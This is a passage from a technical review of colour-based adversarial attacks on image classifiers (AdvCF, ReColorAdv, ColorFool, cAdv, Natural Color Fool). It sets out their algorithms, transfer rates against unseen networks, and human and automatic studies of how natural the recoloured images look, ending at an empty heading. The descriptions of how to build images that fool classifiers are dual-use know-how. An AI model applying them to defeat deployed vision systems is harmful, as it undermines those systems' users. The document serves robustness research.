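A global rule treats all pixels of the same colour alike, regardless of where they are or what object they belong to. If a wooden door matches a person's skin, any rule that turns the door green also turns the face green. ColorFool can avoid recolouring the person, at least when its segmentation is correct.

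AdvCF couples more pixels than ReColorAdv does. ReColorAdv must change two pixels identically only if they have the same full colour, and similarly if their colours are close. AdvCF must give two pixels the same new value in any channel where they already match. For example, it must give dark grass (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and a blue sea (0.3, 0.5, 0.8) the same new red and green values.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a remedy, which is to segment the image and give every region its own curves, with a weight $w_n$ on the penalty for region $n$:

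$$\min_\theta\ \sum_n \Big[ J\big(F_{\theta_n}(x \cdot M_n)\big) + \lambda \sum_i w_n \Big(\theta_{n,i} - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2 \Big], \qquad \sum_n w_n = 1.$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $M_n$ is the mask for region $n$. The paper's example is a photograph of cats on a blanket. Weighting the cats heavily and the blanket lightly put most of the change into the blanket, which could plausibly be any colour. Reversing the weights gave a less realistic picture. This remedy brings back ColorFool's dependence on segmentation, and someone still has to choose the weights.

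### Banding and colour casts

A steep curve can break a smooth gradient into visible stripes, known as banding. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per channel, so with $K = 64$ each piece of the curve covers four levels. At $\epsilon = 16$ the steepest possible piece has a slope of about 13 (own arithmetic). That slope would put neighbouring levels in a clear sky about 13 levels apart and magnify faint camera noise by the same factor.

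That is the extreme case, with one steep piece and all the others at their lower limit. A more balanced curve maps 0.2 to 0.8, with a slope of 4 below 0.2 and 1/4 above it. Dark areas become coarse, and bright areas lose detail because groups of four levels merge into one.

The published step size may encourage uneven curves. Zhao and colleagues use steps of length 1, although each parameter's range is only 0.23 wide. Spread over 192 parameters, one step moves a typical parameter by about a third of its range (own arithmetic), so many parameters probably end at one of their limits. They nevertheless describe the resulting colours as homogeneous and don't mention banding.

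Separate curves also tint neutral colours. A grey pixel has equal amounts of red, green and blue, and it stays grey only if all three curves give the same output for that value. Applying the four-piece curve from the worked example to the red channel alone turns a mid-grey of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) into (0.45, 0.6, 0.6), a muted teal, and a darker grey of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) into (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), a stronger teal. It leaves (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) unchanged.

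A grey wall that runs from sunlight into shade would therefore stay grey in the sun and turn teal in the shade. Coloured light would have tinted the sunlit end too, so viewers can't easily attribute the tint to the lighting. ReColorAdv's green and purple car has the same fault, since its colour also changes with brightness.

A curve that changes only lightness would avoid the colour cast. *ALA* (Adversarial Lightness Attack, 2022) uses such a curve in a similar gradient-optimised filter and claims to produce more natural-looking images.

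ReColorAdv also makes colours fade at high strength. Zhao and colleagues found this with a cap of 51/255 and blamed limits that are looser for lightness than for colour. Their explanation depends on the figure of 3 units for U and V. If the code follows the paper's scaling instead, U and V have looser limits than lightness.

### What an explicit filter buys

Zhao and colleagues call AdvCF human-interpretable because anyone can look at its curves and reproduce the altered picture in ordinary editing software. They say the same of the hue shift and ColorFool, whose operations are simple, but not of ReColorAdv, because of its interpolation and smoothness term, or of cAdv, because a neural network produces its colours.

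A tester can control the transformation directly through two parameters, $\epsilon$ and $K$, and can increase $\epsilon$ step by step to record when a classifier starts to fail. ReColorAdv gives less direct control because its cap applies in CIELUV. In the version with a cap of 16/255, the largest change to an RGB value was 64 on the 0–255 scale. cAdv has no cap, and its user can only vary the number and location of the hints.

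An explicit filter can also imitate a style. Zhao and colleagues added a term that pulls the result towards a copy of the photograph treated with an Instagram filter, so that the picture looks deliberately edited. On their own, two such filters, Nashville and Toaster, lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%. When AdvCF imitated the same styles, accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%. The styled images transferred less well between models, however. In the earlier version of the experiment, 20.8% and 21.5% of those made for Inception-V3 also fooled ResNet50, compared with 37.0% for plain AdvCF.

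AdvCF's curves are interpretable only in a limited sense. They show exactly how the colours changed, but not why the classifier's label changed. A photographer would bend a curve at three or four points, not 64, and no one would draw AdvCF's curves by hand. ReColorAdv's grid also resembles a standard editing tool, the 3D lookup table, which film and photo editors use to interpolate colours.

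## Natural Color Fool: colours taken from real scenes

Natural Color Fool (NCF), the 2022 attack by Yuan and colleagues, takes its colours from photographs of real scenes. ColorFool instead uses colour ranges based on its designers' judgement, and AdvCF's colour curves don't depend on what the picture shows. An NCF attacker uses a substitute model's scores and gradients to make the image, and relies on it also fooling the target model.

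Yuan and colleagues argue that ReColorAdv and cAdv, like ColorFool, transfer poorly because they restrict the search space to keep images looking natural. ReColorAdv caps every colour change, and cAdv keeps the colours that its network predicts with confidence. Yuan and colleagues wanted larger changes that still look natural, so they used data to decide which colours are natural.

### The colour library

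The library covers the 150 region types in ADE20K, the dataset of labelled scenes used to train ColorFool's segmentation network. It holds 20 colour distributions for each type, 3,000 in all.

Afifi, Price and colleagues (2019) developed the method in *Image Recoloring Based on Object Color Distributions* so that software could suggest attractive variations of a photograph. They reduced every labelled region in 20,210 photographs to a palette of 20 colours, with the share of pixels that each colour covers. They compared palettes by earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one palette into another, where work is the amount of colour moved times the distance it moves. A clustering algorithm then merged similar palettes step by step until 20 groups remained for each region type.

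Yuan and colleagues pick one region at random to represent each group, because the group's average might not look natural. For skies, Afifi and colleagues describe three main kinds of palette: blue by day, yellow or red at dusk and dawn, and dark at night. NCF can therefore use sunset colours for a sky, whereas ColorFool's rule would make the sky blue.

The region types are coarse, however. "Animal" is a single type, so a white egret may draw the colours of a brown cow.

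### The algorithm

1. Segment the image and measure the share $w_r$ of the picture that each region type $r$ covers.
2. For each type present, draw one of its 20 colour distributions, $c_r$, at random.
3. Merge the draws into one target distribution, weighted by area: $H = \sum_r w_r c_r$.
4. In CIELAB, compute the 3×3 matrix $T$ that gives the image the same mean colour and the same spread of colours as $H$. Apply it to every pixel.
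5. Do steps 2 to 4 for 50 draws and keep the one with the highest loss on the substitute model.
6. Adjust $T$ with 15 gradient steps that raise the loss further, keeping each entry within 0.2 of its starting value.
7. Run steps 2 to 6 ten times and return the image with the highest loss.

The loss is the substitute model's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the true label. Unlike ReColorAdv's similar loss, it has no upper limit, so the search keeps increasing it after the predicted label has changed.

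Afifi and colleagues first pick a colour group for the picture's main object, then look for the other objects' colours in photographs from the same group, so a sunset sky tends to come with grass photographed at sunset. NCF can combine a sunset sky with grass photographed at noon because it draws colours for each region type independently.

### The formula for the matrix

Write $\mu_x$ and $\mu_H$ for the mean colours of the image and the target, and $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_H$ for their covariance matrices. A covariance matrix lists how much each channel varies and how far the channels vary together. A pixel with colour $x$ becomes

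$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad T = \Sigma_x^{-1/2}\Big(\Sigma_x^{1/2}\,\Sigma_H\,\Sigma_x^{1/2}\Big)^{1/2}\Sigma_x^{-1/2}.$$

The power 1/2 means the matrix square root. With only one channel, $T$ would be the target's standard deviation divided by the image's. The attack would subtract the image's average from each pixel value, multiply the result by $T$, and add the target's average.

With three channels, many different matrices produce the required mean and covariance, and some of them would swap black and white. Pitié and Kokaram, in *The Linear Monge-Kantorovitch Linear Colour Mapping for Example-Based Colour Transfer*, derived this one for film production, where editors need shots taken in different light to match. It comes from Monge–Kantorovich theory, the mathematics of moving material as efficiently as possible. Of all the matrices that fit, only this one minimises the average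 squared distance the colours move. Pitié and Kokaram point out that the brightest areas therefore stay the brightest. They got the best results in CIELAB.

An example with two channels, a and b, shows the formula at work. Suppose a photograph is half sky and half dry field. The sky averages (0, −30), a blue, and the field (0, 30), a straw colour. Within each half, both channels scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 10. NCF draws an orange sunset, (30, 40), for the sky and green, (−30, 20), for the field, with the same scatter. The mean colour then has to move from (0, 0) to (0, 30), and the matrices are (own arithmetic, like the rest of this example)

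$$\Sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1000 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma_H = \begin{pmatrix} 1000 & 300 \\ 300 & 200 \end{pmatrix}, \quad T \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.87 & 0.42 \\ 0.42 & 0.43 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The average sky colour becomes $T(0, -30) + (0, 30) \approx (-13, 17)$, and the average field colour becomes $(13, 43)$. So the sky turns a dull yellowish green and the field turns orange, roughly the reverse of the colours NCF sampled.

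### One matrix for the whole picture

The colours swapped because the merged target $H$ does not record which region each colour belongs to. A green sky over an orange field has the same mean and covariance as an orange sky over a green field. The formula produces whichever arrangement changes the original colours less. The original field is straw-coloured and the sky is blue, so the result is the wrong arrangement, with a green sky over an orange field.

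Yuan and colleagues write that the mapping approximately replaces each region type's colours with the ones drawn for it, but their algorithm computes only one matrix per draw and applies it to the whole image. The region types influence the target, but unlike ColorFool's masks, they don't confine any change to a region.

Lightness can prevent a swap if the sky is much lighter than the field in both the photograph and the draws, because the matrix then ties the sky's new colour to its brightness. In the example, the difference would have to exceed about 35 units of L (own derivation), but the pale blue sky and green grass used earlier to illustrate the hue shift are only 23 units apart.

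The colour drawn for a small region has little effect on that region's final colour. Suppose a person with skin of (a, b) = (15, 20) fills a tenth of a picture, in front of a beige wall of (5, 15). NCF draws a light blue, (0, −25), for the wall and happens to draw the existing skin colour for the person. With a scatter of 5 units in each region, the wall ends up close to the drawn blue, at (0, −22), but the skin becomes a pale mauve, (13, −5) (own arithmetic, ignoring lightness).

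Neither example produces exactly the colours that NCF drew. Matching the mean and covariance reproduces a distribution only if it is Gaussian, and the colours in a picture of a few distinct objects are usually far from Gaussian. NCF's colours are therefore related to those of real scenes, but the library doesn't guarantee that any particular colour in the result is natural for its object. Afifi and colleagues used the same mapping and left finding a more suitable one to future work.

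The matrix also magnifies small colour differences when the target is more colourful than the photograph. In the sky example, it multiplies differences in a by 2.9. A misty picture whose a values have a standard deviation of 2 would need a factor of about 6 to match a target with a standard deviation of 12, and camera noise would grow by the same factor.

The gradient search can add a tint that depends on brightness. If the entry linking L to a rises by the full 0.2, a grey 30 units lighter than the picture's average shifts 6 units towards red, and a grey 30 units darker shifts 6 units towards green (own arithmetic). Photographers sometimes tint highlights and shadows differently, so the effect needn't look suspicious. In Yuan and colleagues' examples, the search makes almost no visible difference.

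A single matrix also prevents several faults of the earlier attacks. ColorFool's hard borders can't occur, because neighbouring pixels with similar colours stay similar. If the segmentation network misses part of an arm, only the area shares change, and only slightly. The faint red that a carpet casts on a white wall changes along with the carpet.

NCF also preserves most fine detail. Two different colours stay different unless clipping merges them, whereas AdvCF can also merge colours where its curves are flat. Yuan and colleagues noticed that plants lost detail in AdvCF's images and found the details intact in NCF's.

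### How the six attacks transfer

Yuan and colleagues tested all six attacks at their default settings on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible photographs. The transfer rates given earlier for ColorFool and the hue shift come from this test. The table shows the share of images that each network misclassified when the attacker used ResNet-18 as the substitute.

| Attack | ResNet-18 (attacked) | VGG-19 | VGG-19, adjusted | DeiT-S | Mean of eight unseen networks |
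|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 11.4% | – | 5.8% | 11.5% |
| NCF | 92.9% | 72.1% | 68.5% | 32.8% | 57.0% |
| Hue shift | 93.4% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 22.2% | 37.7% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | 40.8% | 33.2% | 30.4% | 40.6% |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 39.9% | 32.2% | 17.3% | 34.5% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 27.8% | 18.5% | 9.2% | 24.5% |
| AdvCF (ACE) | 99.4% | 26.0% | 16.5% | 9.1% | 21.5% |

The published figures include errors that the network also makes on untouched photographs, and VGG-19 misclassifies 11.4% of those. The adjusted column estimates success on the photographs that VGG-19 originally got right, assuming that recolouring never corrects a mistake. The adjusted figures and the means are this report's own calculations. The adjustment widens the relative gaps, with NCF's rate going from 2.8 to 4.2 times AdvCF's.

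NCF did best in 30 of the 32 tests on unseen networks, across all four substitutes Yuan and colleagues tried (own count). Its success rate in those tests averaged 54.5%, 15 points above the hue shift, which came second. Yuan and colleagues fixed the random seed and reported no error bars. With 1,000 photographs, NCF's 25-point lead on VGG-19 can't be chance, but its 2.4-point lead over cAdv on DeiT-S could be. NCF also had the highest success rates against models with defences.

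On ResNet-18 itself, NCF was the weakest of the six attacks, which fits its small number of parameters. The final image depends on 12 numbers (nine matrix entries and three mean values), as many as in Chen and colleagues' simplest colour transformation and far fewer than AdvCF or cAdv can adjust. This gives an attacker little room to exploit the peculiarities of one network, so a recolouring that fools the substitute is more likely to fool others.

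This seems to conflict with the complaint about small search spaces. NCF's search space has far fewer dimensions than those of the gradient attacks, but it allows much larger colour changes because nothing limits the distance between the original and target colours. Unlike the hue shift and ColorFool, NCF also doesn't stop at the first success. Both features should help transfer, since larger colour changes transferred better in the earlier results.

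The default settings probably exaggerate NCF's lead. In this comparison, 15.5% of the AdvCF images made for Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-50, compared with 47.7% for NCF. A stronger version of AdvCF reached 37.0% for the same pair of networks in Zhao and colleagues' test. On a count closer to that test's, which leaves out images misclassified before any attack, NCF's 47.7% becomes 43.5% (own arithmetic). The two tests differ in other ways, but most of the 32-point gap seems to come from how strongly each attack changes the colours. A fair ranking would compare the attacks at equal image quality, but Yuan and colleagues' only evidence on quality is example pictures and NIMA scores.

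The NCF paper also includes Grad-CAM heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer. In its examples, VGG-19 still relied mainly on the object under the other five attacks, but on other parts of the picture under NCF. These few heat maps suggest that NCF disturbs the network's processing more than the other attacks do, but they can't explain the transfer rates.

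### What each part contributes

Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each one matters, using Inception-v3 as the substitute model. The last column is the mean over eight unseen networks, calculated for this report.

| Version | Inception-v3 (attacked) | Unseen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 19.2% | 11.1% |
| One random draw | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Best of 50 draws | 51.6% | 34.3% |
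| Best of 500 draws | 66.1% | 38.5% |
| Best of 50, then gradient search | 70.5% | 40.3% |
| Full NCF | 83.8% | 46.8% |

The most surprising result is that images recoloured with one random draw, with the colours chosen without using any network, fooled unseen networks more often than images that cAdv (25.1%), AdvCF (20.1%) and ReColorAdv (18.8%) had optimised against Inception-v3. Yuan and colleagues conclude that using random colours directly is ineffective. That's reasonable for Inception-v3, where one draw adds only 8 points to the clean error, but less so for the other networks, where it adds 15 on average. Random recolouring alone therefore accounts for over a third of the error that NCF adds to the clean error on unseen networks.

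However, Inception-v3 is a poor substitute model for the gradient attacks. With ResNet-18, cAdv averaged 40.6%, well above the average for a random draw.

Choosing the best of 50 draws adds 8 points on unseen networks, and the gradient search and restarts together add another 12.5. NCF needs both to clearly beat the hue shift, which reached 39.8% with the same substitute. Going beyond ten restarts added little.

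The colour library matters more than the gradient search. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of region types with library colours from 0 to 150. With none, the target colours are the image's own, so $T$ starts as the identity matrix and only the gradient search can change the colours. Without library colours, transfer to VGG-19 fell from 57.6% to 18.6%, and to ResNet-50 from 47.6% to 14.2%. Most of the gain came from the first 30 types, perhaps because a few common ones, such as walls, sky and trees, cover much of a typical photograph.

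The choice of segmentation network makes little difference. With ResNet-18 as the substitute, transfer to VGG-19 was 72.1% with Swin-T masks, 69.1% with OCRNet and 68.0% with Deeplabv3+. This would be expected if the masks affect only the area weights.

Combining the raw scores of three substitute models (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2) made the attack more successful than using the best single substitute. The success rate rose from 66.7% to 71.6% on ResNet-50 and from 32.8% to 37.0% on DeiT-S.

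### Vision transformers

Vision transformers vary widely in how well they resist NCF. Images made for ResNet-18 fooled XCiT-N12 in 55.3% of cases and ViT-S in 53.0%, about as often as they fooled the convolutional network DenseNet-121 (55.3%). They fooled DeiT-S much less often, in 32.8% of cases.

Yuan and colleagues also used ViT-S and XCiT-N12 as substitutes. The resulting NCF images fooled three convolutional networks 59.8% of the time on average, compared with 48.3% for the hue shift and 36.8% for cAdv. On other transformers, NCF's average was 40.3% and its lead over cAdv shrank to 4.5 percentage points (own arithmetic). cAdv fooled DeiT-S more often than NCF did with both substitutes.

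The Natural Color Fool (NCF) paper suggests that attacks transfer poorly between transformers because each processing block can produce its own summary of the image, while the attack's loss uses only the final one. The paper's results also fit a simpler explanation, that some of these transformers are hard to fool whichever substitute model is used. NCF's success rate on DeiT-S was 23.8% to 32.8% with convolutional substitutes, 25.9% with ViT-S and 36.1% with XCiT-N12. If the loss were the main problem, images made with convolutional substitutes should have done clearly better than those made with transformers.

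### Beyond a single recolouring

Yuan and colleagues name the library's 20 fixed distributions per type as a limitation and propose a continuous range of colours. Using one matrix for the whole picture is arguably the tighter limit. A picture with five region types already allows 3.2 million combinations of draws, but the attack reduces each combination to a mean and a covariance before changing any pixels. A separate matrix for each region would give that region the colours drawn for it, but would also introduce borders between regions, as in ColorFool.

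Later attacks have mostly gone beyond changing colour. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a shift towards diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and can alter much more of a picture. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, criticise the older attacks for changing only one property of an image, such as its colour. But they also found that slight changes to a diffusion model's internal representation can alter a picture's content severely. NCF can't change the shape of a bird, for example, though it can give the bird the wrong colours.

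## How natural the recoloured images look

All six attacks are supposed to produce natural-looking images, and their developers have mostly supported that claim with example pictures and automatic quality scores. The few tests on people conflict sharply. In one study, workers could barely tell cAdv's images from untouched photographs, while in another, participants rated them close to "definitely modified" on average.

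### What NIMA scores measure

NIMA (neural image assessment) is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. It scores each picture without comparing it to the original. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues used a version trained on AVA, a large collection of photographs rated for aesthetic appeal. The table shows the average scores of images made to fool ResNet-50. The Places365 photographs are the privacy-sensitive scenes.

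| Images | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 5.23 | 5.02 | 4.91 |
| ColorFool | 5.24 | 5.22 | 5.04 |
| ColorFool-r (no protected regions) | 5.24 | 5.24 | 5.05 |
| Hue shift | 4.80 | 5.05 | 5.01 |
| BIM (norm-bounded) | 4.88 | 4.88 | 4.90 |

ColorFool's images scored at least as well as the untouched photographs on all three datasets, and Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't reduce perceived quality. But recolouring can hardly make a photograph look more natural than it did before, and the hue shift also scored higher than the untouched photographs on two of the three datasets, even though it produced green faces and purple grass.

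ColorFool-r gives an even clearer reason to doubt that the score measures natural colour. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues call its colours unrealistic, yet it scored as well as ColorFool, so the regional limits, which exist only to keep colours natural, made no difference to the score. AVA's ratings concern how attractive a photograph is, so training on them probably does little to teach a network what colour grass should be.

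Image size also distorts the comparison. In the published examples, only the two versions of ColorFool keep the photograph's original resolution. On ImageNet, the other five attacks scored between 4.80 and 4.97, well below the 5.23 for untouched images, although at least two of them make changes too small to notice. On CIFAR-10, where every image is 32×32 pixels, BIM scored almost the same as the untouched images. Resizing may therefore explain much of the drop on ImageNet, including part of the drop for the hue shift.

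Yuan and colleagues scored all six attacks on 1,000 photographs of the same size, using two versions of NIMA. One was trained on AVA and the other on TID2013, a collection of pictures with faults such as noise and blur.

| Images | NIMA trained on AVA | NIMA trained on TID2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 5.033 | 4.457 |
| AdvCF (ACE) | 5.008 | 4.328 |
| NCF | 4.939 | 4.360 |
| Hue shift | 4.924 | 4.326 |
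| ColorFool | 4.918 | 4.439 |
| ReColorAdv | 4.886 | 4.117 |
| cAdv | 4.718 | 4.220 |

Yuan and colleagues seem to have swapped two labels, calling the AVA version "technical" and the TID2013 version "aesthetics". NCF ranked second among the attacks on both versions' scores, about 0.1 below the untouched photographs, and they conclude that it doesn't destroy perceptual quality.

ColorFool no longer matched the untouched photographs in this test, and on the AVA version it scored no better than the hue shift. One would expect this if image size had helped it in the earlier comparison. The AVA version also ranks AdvCF first and cAdv last, whereas Zhao and colleagues' workers preferred cAdv to AdvCF about two-thirds of the time. The two tests used different settings, but the reversal gives reason to doubt that the score can substitute for human judgement.

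### Choosing between two photographs

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on 598 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each trial, a worker saw an altered and an untouched photograph for three seconds and had up to five minutes to say which was realistic. At least ten workers judged each pair. An attack's preference score is the share of trials in which workers chose the altered image, so 0.5 means they couldn't tell the difference.

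The table also gives the largest change to any single value in an image, averaged across images, on a scale from 0 to 1. C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack. Like BIM, it normally makes small changes.

| Attack | Largest change | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.054 | 0.506 |
| BIM | 0.051 | 0.497 |
| BIM, much stronger | 0.21 | 0.355 |
| BIM, strongest | 0.347 | 0.332 |
| cAdv, $k=1$ | not given | 0.427 |
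| cAdv, $k=2$ | 0.489 | 0.437 |
| cAdv, $k=4$ | 0.448 | 0.473 |
| cAdv, $k=8$ | 0.425 | 0.476 |

(The paper's main table swaps the scores of C&W and ordinary BIM. The appendix text and the breakdown by class agree with the order given here.)

As $k$ rises, cAdv takes hints from more colour groups and its images look more natural, but the attack transfers less well and resists defences less. Most of the gain in naturalness comes between $k=2$ and $k=4$. Raising $k$ from 4 to 8 adds only 0.003, which supports Bhattad and colleagues' choice of $k=4$.

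"Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation" concludes that workers had a hard time distinguishing cAdv's images from real ones. The comparison with BIM partly supports this. BIM's score fell sharply when its perturbation limit was raised to 0.21, while cAdv scored far better with changes twice as large. People evidently object much less to smooth patches of colour than to noise.

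The test was not very sensitive, however. Workers picked even the noisiest BIM images as the realistic ones in a third of trials (0.332). If that is roughly the score for an obvious fake, cAdv is over 40% of the way from indistinguishable to obvious at $k=1$ and about 14% at $k=8$ (own arithmetic).

The low sensitivity is probably due partly to how the images were paired. Each attack contributed 200 altered images but 600 pairs, so many of the pairs can't have matched an altered image with its own original. The results by class also suggest this. BIM's changes are nearly invisible, yet its images had a preference of 0.75 for mergansers, a kind of duck, and 0.27 for photocopiers. Both figures should have been close to 0.5 if the workers had been comparing each picture with its own original. The workers seem to have been judging the subjects as well as the colours, which would pull every attack's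 average towards 0.5.

Comparing cAdv with BIM within each class removes some of this bias. At $k=4$, cAdv scored on average 0.05 lower than BIM on the four animal classes and 0.01 higher on the four classes of man-made objects (averages calculated for this report). This would fit with animals having more predictable colours, but the differences are small, and four classes of each kind are too few to establish a pattern.

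The study didn't include any of the hue shift's images, although Bhattad and colleagues call them unrealistic.

### SCOOTER: screening the raters

Human tests of unrestricted attacks often lack basic safeguards such as attention checks and a calculation of how many participants are needed. Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to provide these safeguards. The revised version of their paper covers 346 participants and six attacks, three of them colour-based (the hue shift, cAdv and NCF). A different group of participants rated each attack.

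The participants came from Prolific, a service that recruits people for online studies, and had all declared that they were fluent in English and not colour-blind. They then had to pass these checks:

1. A colour-vision test with five images, modelled on the dotted plates that opticians use. One mistake ended the session.
2. A page of instructions, then six pairs of photographs, each with one edited picture. Participants had to find the edited one in at least five pairs. Fazlija and colleagues made the edits by hand, so the test didn't train anyone to spot a particular attack.
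3. Six attention checks scattered through the main task. Three were badly corrupted photographs and three were pictures with a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Two failures disqualified the participant.

The hue-shift study invited 128 people and kept 74. Of the others, 17 failed the colour test, 16 the comprehension test and 5 the attention checks, and the remaining 16 left or had technical problems. Many of those who failed the colour test never chose the answer "I don't see a digit", so some were probably careless rather than colour-blind.

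Each remaining participant rated 50 real and 50 altered images, shown one at a time in random order, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants didn't necessarily see both versions of the same photograph.

SCOOTER's instructions to raters define "modified" broadly, to include Instagram filters and unusual colouring that is consistent across the whole picture, such as greyscale. They also warn that indoor lighting can turn a real photograph yellow. The ratings therefore measure whether people who are looking for edits think they have found one. This test is stricter than Zhao and colleagues' criterion that an image should avoid suspicion, because a filtered holiday photograph is plainly edited but not suspicious. AdvCF's images would fail SCOOTER's test because they imitate Instagram styles, which the instructions count as modifications.

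### The equivalence test

An ordinary significance test looks for a difference between two averages. If it finds none, the images may look alike, or the study may have had too few participants to reveal the difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the attack. With $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and $\mu_{\text{alt}}$ for the average ratings of real and altered images, an attack passes only if the data support

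$$-0.2 \le \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{alt}} \le 0.2.$$

The procedure, called two one-sided tests, checks each limit separately at the 5% significance level. An attack passes only if the results rule out both a gap above 0.2 and a gap below −0.2. A statistical model accounts for different participants having seen different images.

The margin of 0.2 comes from a simulation. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the three colour studies and recalculated the average rating of the real images for each group. In the most variable study, this average ranged from 0.748 to 1.114, slightly less than 0.2 on either side of the full average of 0.921. The margin reflects how much ratings vary between groups of people and is a poor guide to how large a difference a viewer would care about. However, the measured gaps were so wide that another reasonable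 margin would have led to the same conclusion.

### The images and the network under attack

The attacks had to fool a ResNet-50 that others had trained on adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose this network because small changes would rarely fool it, which makes the test of naturalness harder.

Their choice of photographs made it harder still. They started from ImageNet's validation set, removed pictures with no ImageNet object or more than one, and looked for those the network classified correctly with the highest confidence. They then discarded by hand any with watermarks, coloured borders, filters or other signs of editing. This left 2,966 photographs, at most three per class.

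Removing edited pictures matters because the real images serve as the baseline. Some photographs in the widely used 2017 competition set, which Yuan and colleagues also used, have watermarks or colour filters, so a careful rater would mark them as modified even before any attack.

### No attack passed

| Attack | Success rate | Altered images | Real images | Gap | GPT-4o, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
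| Hue shift | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 | −0.905 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 | −1.409 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 | −1.502 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 | −1.510 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 | +0.498 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 | −0.628 |

The last three attacks use diffusion models. All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the permitted margin. The result held when Fazlija and colleagues applied stricter filters for inattention to the colour studies, which moved the average rating of altered images by only about 0.015. Splitting the data by age, sex or time of day didn't reverse the result in any group.

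The hue shift, the oldest and simplest of the three colour attacks, got the best ratings. Fazlija and colleagues describe its images as subtly greyish, which fits the fact that the attack's later trials can remove most of the saturation. cAdv added distinct patches of colour, and NCF often coloured the whole picture strongly. In Fazlija and colleagues' example of a green lizard, NCF produced an unrealistic red.

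cAdv and NCF scored almost the same on altered images, and the difference of 0.013 is too small to rank them. NCF's wider gap comes mainly from the real images, which its participants rated higher. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that NCF's colours were so obvious that people could more easily recognise a picture without them. Ratings of real images also fell when the fakes were subtle, as with AdvPP and ACA. The participants were evidently judging each picture against the others they had seen, so small differences between studies mean little.

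The diffusion attacks change images in different ways. DiffAttack smooths textures and damages text, AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds, and ACA produces a practically new picture that only vaguely resembles the original. Participants spent about 23 minutes on the AdvPP and ACA studies, compared with 18 or 19 on the other four.

### Each group judged a different set of photographs

Participants saw only images that had fooled the network. The hue shift succeeded on about 420 of the 2,966 photographs, cAdv on about 910 and NCF on about 2,730 (own arithmetic). The ratings are therefore not directly comparable, because the images for each method were drawn from a different set of photographs.

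Rating only the successful images probably makes the hue shift seem more natural than it is. The photographs on which it succeeded are likely to be those where the network was easiest to fool, and for some of them an early trial with little change in saturation may have been enough. On the other 86%, it ran out of trials and produced no successful image to rate. NCF's set, by contrast, includes nearly all the difficult photographs. An attack could even improve its average rating by giving up whenever it needed garish colours.

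NCF's low rating may still be justified, because the attack doesn't stop when it first fools the classifier and so strongly recolours even photographs that are easy to attack. A fairer comparison would use only photographs on which all three colour attacks succeeded. Fazlija and colleagues have published the images and ratings, so anyone could run this comparison, although some photographs have very few ratings.

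### Other automatic judges

A full SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues looked for a cheaper substitute. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each picture separately, using a prompt based on the participants' instructions. The model gave real photographs an average rating of 1.81 and rated 95.8% of them as real. It marked 89.1% of the hue shift's images as modified, 90.2% of cAdv's and 94.7% of NCF's, ranking the three attacks in the same order as people did.

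It did much worse on subtler changes to shape and texture, catching only 29.5% of AdvPP's images. Fazlija and colleagues recommend it as a rough first screen. Rating an altered copy of every photograph would cost about $5.

Conventional metrics matched human ratings less well. Fazlija and colleagues calculated eight such metrics for each attack and awarded points by rank, from 5 for the best attack to 0 for the worst. NCF had the lowest human ratings but came first, with 31 points out of 40. The hue shift and DiffAttack each scored 21, cAdv 19, AdvPP 17 and ACA 11, although people found AdvPP the least conspicuous.

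They take this as evidence that such metrics can't replace people. That is probably right, but the number of images may also have skewed the result. Seven of the eight metrics compare the full set of altered images with the full set of real ones, and NCF's set contains a version of nearly every real photograph. AdvPP's set contains about 240 pictures, which can't match the variety of 2,966. On one of these metrics, the Fréchet distance, the ranking closely follows the number of images, except for cAdv (own comparison). An attack thus scores better for succeeding often, regardless of how its pictures look. Recalculating the metrics on equally large sets of the same photographs would remove this advantage.

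Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 metrics that compare each altered image with its original, measuring how well they matched human ratings with a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The most consistent, a neural-network metric called TOPIQ, reached 0.459 for the hue shift but only 0.127 for NCF and −0.057 for cAdv. SSIM, which Chen and colleagues used to judge their colour transformation, had the lowest correlation of the 15 for the hue shift, at 0.071.

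The small number of ratings per image must account for some of the weak correlation. An average hue-shift image had about nine ratings, but an NCF image had fewer than two (own arithmetic), which makes its average score noisy and hard for any metric to predict. Most ratings for cAdv and NCF were also near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation to predict. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation with those ratings was still only 0.097.

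### Do less natural images transfer better?

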